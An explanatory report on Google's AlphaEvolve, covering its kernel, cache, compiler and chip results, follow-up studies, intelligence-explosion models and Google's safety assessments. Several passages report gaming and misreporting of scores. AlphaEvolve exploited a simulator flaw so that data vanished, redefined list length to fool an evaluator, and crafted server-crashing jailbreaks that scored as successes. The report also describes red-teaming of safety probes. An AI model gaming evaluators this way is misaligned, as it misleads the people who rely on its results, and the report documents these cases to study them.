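Google's two accounts from May 2025 differ on how much work AlphaEvolve saved. In the white paper, Novikov and colleagues write that it reduced several months of engineering to days of automated experiments, while the launch announcement says it reduced weeks of engineering to days. Neither account gives the time engineers spent preparing the experiments.

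The closest public parallel is *Waypoint* (2026), which used the open-source system OpenEvolve to find tiling heuristics for matrix multiplication on ordinary processors. The researchers started from six programs with different approaches, including one that used the processor's cache sizes to limit the choice of tiles. They compared the evolved heuristics with the best tiles from an exhaustive search. Google compared its heuristic only with the one its experts had written, so the 23% doesn't show how close the new tiles are to the best possible.

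### A TPU circuit and FlashAttention

The scheduling and tiling heuristics could only choose among options that were already valid. Google also used AlphaEvolve to edit designs where a mistake would produce wrong results, so those edits needed separate checks.

One of these designs was an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit. Engineers describe such circuits in code, which software called synthesis tools then converts into logic gates. The aim was to reduce the circuit's area and power consumption. AlphaEvolve found a simple edit that removed some unnecessary bits, the TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly, and Google included it in an upcoming chip. Novikov and colleagues give no figure for the area or power saved, and they acknowledge that the synthesis tools found the same improvement independently. The finished chip would therefore probably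 have been much the same without AlphaEvolve, which only found the saving at an earlier stage.

Google's later accounts leave out this concession. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, write that AlphaEvolve sped up the design of the next TPUs by finding more efficient circuits. In May 2026, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, described a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went straight into the next generation of chips. It is unclear whether he meant the circuit from 2025 or a new one.

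AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a widely used way of computing attention, the core operation of the transformers behind most LLMs. The team chose a version that one model used on GPUs to serve users at large scale. AlphaEvolve edited intermediate code that Google's XLA compiler had generated and already heavily optimised. Engineers rarely change this code by hand. The FlashAttention kernel became 32% faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs became 15% faster.

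During the search, the evaluator compared every edited version with the original on random inputs. This test can miss rare errors, so human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The speed-up applies to one configuration of one model, and the launch announcement describes it as "up to" 32.5%. Novikov and colleagues suggest that such edits could be used in compilers in the future.

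### Tests on public kernels

Researchers outside Google have tried similar systems on public kernels, with mixed results. *K-Search* (2026) reported that LLM-written kernels rarely beat FlashInfer, a library that experts had tuned by hand, in its experiments. OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve scored less than half as much as the search method the paper proposed.

Engineers at NVIDIA had more success a month later. In *AVO* (Chen, Ye et al., 2026), they gave an LLM agent seven days to improve an attention kernel for the company's B200 GPU. Unlike AlphaEvolve's LLMs, which only propose edits, this agent could read manuals, run tests and fix its own code before submitting a version. The best of its 40 versions was up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 and up to 3.5% faster than NVIDIA's own cuDNN library, each of which had taken experts months to optimise for this generation of chips. In some settings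 the difference was too small to measure reliably.

The NVIDIA team tuned and tested the kernel on the same settings, which could have exaggerated the gain. However, the agent adapted the kernel to a related form of attention in half an hour, and the adapted kernel was again up to 9.3% faster than FlashAttention-4. In a separate comparison with equal running time, the agent did about 31% better than the best of three evolutionary systems. The study therefore shows that LLMs can improve on expert kernels, but it is weaker evidence for AlphaEvolve's method.

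Kernels for TPUs are closer to Google's work on Gemini. *JAXBench* (2026), a set of 50 TPU tasks published in July, found that automated methods still trailed expert kernels, partly because LLMs' training data includes little code in Pallas, the tool Google's engineers use to write TPU kernels. By September, the agents in *MaxKernel* (2026) matched or beat most of the hand-tuned kernels in its tests. On one type of attention, the agents' kernel ran 6.74 times as fast as the baseline, compared with 2.41 times for the experts' kernel. On a related type, the experts' kernel ran 4.65 times as fast as the baseline and the agents' ran 1.42 times as fast.

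These studies make it credible that AlphaEvolve beat Google's experts on some kernels. They can't confirm the 23% or 32% speedup, because the size of each speedup depends on how well Google had tuned the code that AlphaEvolve started from.

### Infrastructure results from 2026

On 7 May 2026 Novikov and colleagues published an update on AlphaEvolve's first year. They reported that Google now used the system regularly in designing TPUs, and that it had found better cache policies, made the Spanner database more efficient and helped shrink software by nearly 9%. Papers by Google researchers appear to describe the cache and software results in more detail.

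A cache is a small, fast memory for data that a processor is likely to need again. When it is full, a replacement policy determines what to discard. According to the update, AlphaEvolve achieved in two days what had previously taken people months. This matches an experiment in *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which ran AlphaEvolve in a public processor simulator, using public records of Google workloads. The new policy made the processor 8.2% faster than a standard policy that discards the least recently used data; the best earlier policy made it 2.9% faster. On an older, heavily studied set of benchmark programs, AlphaEvolve took 18 days to improve on the best policy by 0.9%.

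The comparison with months of human work is less direct than it sounds, because the months are an estimate of how long people would need to design such a policy by hand, and the two days cover only the automated search. People then had to check that real hardware could implement the policy. Gupta and colleagues tested it only in simulation.

AlphaEvolve also exploited a flaw in the simulator. One early policy seemed to beat the best known one by 3–4%, but only because it made some writes bypass the cache. The simulator did not support this, so the data vanished instead of going to main memory, and the processor had less work to do. The simulator's code included a check against such writes, but the compiler had removed it to make the simulator run faster.

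The software result concerns inlining, in which a compiler replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's code. This can make a program larger or smaller, depending on the function. In *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) had AlphaEvolve write the rule that decides when to inline. The evolved rule reduced the size of more than ten of Google's programs by 8.79% on average, about a quarter of a percentage point more than the 8.52% achieved by Google's existing neural network for the task. The new rule's main advantage is that it is 143 lines of ordinary code, which engineers can add to the compiler without a neural network.

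Making programs faster was harder than making them smaller. After about a week, a search that started from scratch with Gemini 3 Pro had not beaten the compiler's hand-written rule. The team beat it only by starting from the best rule from an earlier search with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The only account of the Spanner work is a short one in the update. The database saves new data in batches and merges them later, so it writes the same data to storage several times. AlphaEvolve refined the heuristics for merging, which reduced write amplification, the ratio of data written to data received, by 20%. Novikov and colleagues do not describe the workload or how they measured the reduction.

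### Release on Google Cloud

Google Cloud offered AlphaEvolve to selected customers from 9 December 2025 and made it generally available on 9 July 2026. In *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) explain that the evaluator can run on the customer's own computers, where it fetches candidate programs from Google's service and sends back their scores. InfoQ (2026) noted that the announcement did not include prices.

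Customers have also reported gains from using AlphaEvolve, though these are the companies' own claims. The payments company Klarna reported that it had doubled the training speed of one of its largest machine-learning systems while improving the model's quality. The search took three weeks and tried nearly 6,000 programs. FM Logistic reported a 10.4% improvement in warehouse routing over a method it had already optimised heavily, saving more than 15,000 kilometres of travel a year.

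Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States used AlphaEvolve to write kernels for the AMD GPUs in its Frontier supercomputer. The laboratory compiled the candidates, ran them and checked their numerical accuracy on Frontier. Its researchers called the work an encouraging first step, but their statement in the announcement gives no speed-up figure.

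## Whether AlphaEvolve speeds up AI research

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, and it found a tiling heuristic that cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%, so Gemini has shortened the training of later Gemini models. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that the system is "accelerating AI performance and research velocity". Google's measured speed-ups support the claim about performance, but the claim about research is harder to establish because a faster kernel doesn't necessarily mean that researchers learn things sooner.

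In their 2025 white paper, AlphaEvolve's developers called the gains from this loop moderate and wrote that an improvement takes months to feed into the next version of AlphaEvolve. The heuristic makes Gemini cheaper to train but does not make it better at designing algorithms. To improve the model itself, the developers suggested distillation as a natural next step. This would mean training a new Gemini model to do unaided what the old one could do only with AlphaEvolve's search.

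### How a saving could reach researchers

A saving can speed up research by providing more computing power, by making training runs cheaper or by freeing engineers' time.

The Borg scheduling rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing power, but all of Google's services share it. The rule also balances ordinary processors and memory, while AI training relies mainly on accelerators, so AI researchers probably gain less than the 0.7% figure suggests. Google had used the rule for more than a year before announcing it, so the pace of AI progress in 2025 already reflected any effect it had.

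A 1% cut takes less than a day off a three-month training run. AlphaEvolve has achieved much larger gains on smaller AI models. In their 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues report that the software company Schrödinger used AlphaEvolve to make its models of the forces between atoms about four times as fast, both to train and to run. In another project, AlphaEvolve raised the share of power-grid problems for which a neural network found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. These gains don't feed back into AlphaEvolve, because it doesn't run on those models. Experts had already tuned Gemini's kernels, which probably left less room for improvement.

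Saving engineers' time could matter most, since an engineer who saves weeks on one kernel can work on something else. But the net saving is unknown without figures for the time staff spent on the experiments.

### Why a 1% saving is not an explosion

Savings of 1% in training time compound slowly. Each one leaves 99% of the previous time, so it would take 69 of them to halve it (0.99^69 ≈ 0.5), or about 17 years at one every three months. Several teams could find savings in parallel, but each saving would have to come from a different part of the training process or improve on code that AlphaEvolve had already optimised.

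This calculation assumes that AlphaEvolve doesn't get better at finding savings. Suppose instead that the percentage it saved each round grew in proportion to training speed. Each round would then save 1% of the original training time, rather than 1% of the time remaining, so training time would halve after 50 rounds and reach zero after 100. Training can't take no time, so the assumption must fail at some point, but the example shows that the total speedup depends heavily on whether each improvement helps to find the next.

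Economists' models of research express this more generally. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sets out the standard equation:

growth in A per unit of time = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

When economists apply the equation to AI, A is the efficiency of AI software, or the amount of work it does with a given amount of computing power. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number usually less than doubles what they achieve. The exponent β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as the easy ones run out.

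Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × L^λ / A^β. For this rate to stay steady as software improves, L^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. Doubling research labour therefore supports λ/β doublings of efficiency.

If AI systems can do the research, L is A multiplied by the computing power used to run them, so doubling efficiency also doubles research labour. Growth then accelerates if λ is greater than β, meaning that each doubling of research effort yields more than one doubling of efficiency. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency takes about 13% less time than the one before. If the two values are swapped, each doubling takes about 15% longer, so progress slows even though AI does all the research.

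Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that the evidence favours accelerating progress, with feedback from AI improving AI strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. That argument applies to AI systems that can handle the whole research process, from choosing questions to interpreting experiments, and AlphaEvolve handles only one part. Making Gemini's training 1% cheaper does not give Google 1% more researchers, so the argument has little bearing on AlphaEvolve's present effects.

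*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that the length of each loop also matters. Efficiency can approach infinity at a fixed date, as the simplest accelerating models predict, only if the loop time shrinks towards zero. AlphaEvolve's loop takes months, partly because its developers have to wait for a new Gemini model, and a 1% saving barely shortens that wait.

### Is it recursive self-improvement?

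Two days after the announcement, the technology writer Alberto Romero wrote in *How Google Created an AI That Improves Itself* (2025) that AlphaEvolve "marks the dawn of recursive AI". A month later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, more modestly called AI-assisted research in general "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and distinguished it from an AI system that updates its own code without human help (Fortune, 2025).

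Part of the disagreement is about what the term means. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it for any process in which AI helps to build better AI, even if people still do almost all the work. AlphaEvolve meets that definition, but not one that requires AI systems to run the process themselves, because Google's staff chose the kernel, collected the matrix shapes and wrote the evaluator. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a similar split over AI-assisted research. Some observers see it as a sign that full automation is coming, and others as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

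Davis wrote that AlphaEvolve is no more an agent than a desk calculator is, and that it can address only a remarkably narrow range of problems. He quoted the researcher Simon Frieder, who expected people to use it only for the "narrow slice" of tasks they can present as problems to solve with code.

One reply is that much of AI engineering can be scored automatically, since kernels, compilers and schedulers all have a speed or resource use that a program can measure. Novikov told VentureBeat that the team focuses on problems with clear evaluators because these give fast and reliable feedback. The developers also expected successes to encourage people to write more evaluators, which would lead to more discoveries.

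Davis also saw little reason to expect AlphaEvolve to be useful in science outside mathematics, but later results are evidence against this. According to Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve improved a DNA-sequencing model, cutting errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. It also found quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones. In both cases, though, a program could score the candidates, so these results don't show that AlphaEvolve can work without an evaluator.

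Computing power is a further limit. The developers consider 100 hours of computing per candidate feasible, which adds up to 250,000 hours for a search through 2,500 candidates. Training a full-size Gemini model for each candidate would take far more, so the evaluator has to use a test that needs less computing. Running time is an excellent measure for a kernel, but a small training run may not predict how a new network design will perform at full size. AlphaEvolve is therefore better suited to making a known training method more efficient than to discovering a better one.

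### How much work people still do

Davis pointed out in 2025 that AlphaEvolve has many optional settings, and that finding the right ones might take a lot of experience and experimentation. He therefore found it unclear how powerful the system was "out of the box".

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google staff, partly answers this question. Eleven mathematicians from American and European universities had access to AlphaEvolve for three months and set up more than 2,300 experiments, about 200 each. They typically began with short runs, corrected the problem description or evaluator, and started longer runs only when the setup seemed sound.

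They also had a lot of help. Google's experts had already spent many months learning how to phrase problems for AlphaEvolve, for example by asking for a time-limited search procedure instead of the answer. The team put these lessons into the prompt of an LLM assistant, which turned a plain description of a problem into a starting program and an evaluator. Another LLM checked the setup for known loopholes.

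The first setup was often still wrong. One mathematician was looking for a small set of hyperplanes (flat surfaces in higher dimensions) that together cut every edge of a shape. AlphaEvolve made little progress because the score didn't show whether it was getting closer. The mathematician and a developer discussed using a penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could improve gradually. In another experiment, AlphaEvolve exploited the evaluator by creating a new type of list with a different definition of length. One participant said AlphaEvolve was cheating when they thought it was doing well.

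The assistant saved the mathematicians work. One said they would never have got anywhere if they had needed to write the code themselves, and the group published several papers. But participants could contact the developers throughout, so the study doesn't show what a newcomer could achieve alone. Bäuerle and colleagues also did not measure how long the same research would have taken without AlphaEvolve.

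### A test case from AI safety research

Novikov and colleagues write in their 2026 update that AlphaEvolve has helped develop "critical safety mitigations for frontier AI models". They probably mean the work in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), since the update thanks several of that paper's researchers. The paper is the most detailed public account of using AlphaEvolve on an AI research problem, rather than to make existing code faster.

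Google wants to detect users who ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. A second LLM could check every request, but this would take a lot of compute. A probe is a much smaller classifier that uses the numbers Gemini already computes while processing a request, and it needs less than a ten-thousandth as much compute. Probes trained on short prompts tend to fail on long ones, where a harmful request may be a few lines among hundreds of thousands of words of code. Training on long prompts helps, but it took 22 times as much compute.

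Kramár and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a simple probe and had it test about 2,500 designs. The table compares the results with the best-supported design the researchers made by hand. Overall error is a weighted average that gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests.

| Classifier | Overall error | Attacks missed in long prompts | Known jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple starting probe | 3.53% | 87.88% | 2.40% |
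| AlphaEvolve, early in the run | 2.87% | 7.79% | 42.28% |
| AlphaEvolve, end of the run | 2.53% | 4.76% | 11.28% |
| Hand-designed probe | 2.64% | 3.03% | 2.41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 2.04% | 6.06% | 8.74% |

AlphaEvolve closed about half the gap between the starting probe's performance and the best performance the researchers thought possible. It independently found an idea the researchers had also used, which is to react to the most suspicious part of a prompt instead of averaging over the whole prompt. The final AlphaEvolve probe's performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of the researchers' hand-designed probe.

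As the last column shows, the evolved probes missed more jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) than the starting probe did. The team had left jailbreaks out of the score that AlphaEvolve optimised. Part of the difference may also be that the evolved probes flag requests less readily. The final AlphaEvolve probe raised false alarms on 0.1% of ordinary short requests, compared with 0.7% for the hand-designed probe.

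The researchers also used AlphaEvolve to improve their prompts for attacking their own classifiers. In early runs, the evaluator counted a missing response as a success, so AlphaEvolve wrote jailbreaks long enough to crash the servers. Results also varied randomly between training runs, so AlphaEvolve could select a probe that had scored well by chance. The researchers had to run small searches, check the results on other measures, fix the evaluator and repeat at a larger scale. They concluded that automating some safety research is already possible, but that building a good evaluator takes a lot of work. They recommend the method for safety problems that researchers can express as one or more numbers to optimise.

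### Agents that do more of the work

Newer agents, such as the one NVIDIA used to write kernels, can take over some of the tasks that AlphaEvolve leaves to people. On 13 November 2026, Google Research's *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity’s /teamwork* presented results from teams of agents in mathematics, chemistry, systems software and machine-learning engineering. Google used its Gemini 4 Argon model in this effort. However, Google Research states that all of the work took place "in collaboration with human experts".

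Formal proofs can be checked automatically without a numerical score. A proof checker such as Lean can confirm a complete argument, as it did for OpenAI's theorem on the matrix multiplication exponent, even when no formula could measure how close an unfinished argument was. Proof checkers can therefore be used on many mathematical questions that AlphaEvolve cannot handle. They help less with questions about how a trained network will behave, which researchers usually have to settle by experiment. People still have to decide which theorems are worth proving.

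### How much AI speeds up research in 2026

No public estimate isolates AlphaEvolve's effect on AI research, but some estimates cover AI tools as a whole. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working about three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, which METR defined as what the respondents, their teams or their managers would find valuable (*METR's latest AI survey says developers feel faster, but value is murkier*, 2026). People may use AI for easy tasks that they would otherwise have skipped, which raises speed more than value.

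Clawdbytes (2026) reports that the same respondents put the gain in value at about 1.3 times for March 2025 and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. These are the respondents' own impressions and may be too high. Even if workers produced twice as much value, AI progress wouldn't be twice as fast, because it also depends on computing power and data.

Epoch AI instead looked at finished work, using LLMs to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed for each change that 41 core contributors made to OpenAI's public Codex repository. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributor-days contained changes estimated to take such an engineer more than 24 hours in total, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the contributors would have built less or built it differently.

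A simple model that Thomas Kwa published at METR in February 2026 predicts that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies wrote that their companies were close to automating this work fully, and called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" the automation through international coordination. The think tank IFP examined their argument and found good evidence of rapid progress towards automation, but less understanding of how much this would accelerate AI capabilities.

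### Google's own assessment

Google monitors this risk under its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists machine-learning research as one of four risk areas, alongside cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The latest version of the framework, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dates from April.

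Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assessed the model that AlphaEvolve's cloud version now uses by default. Under the heading of loss of control, it found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also found that AI is automating some components of the work while people remain involved.

This is compatible with the company's 2025 statement about research velocity, because a large speed-up in one component, such as Gemini's matrix multiplication kernel, can have little effect on the whole process. However, Google is judging its own models, and the word "significant" does not rule out a smaller acceleration.
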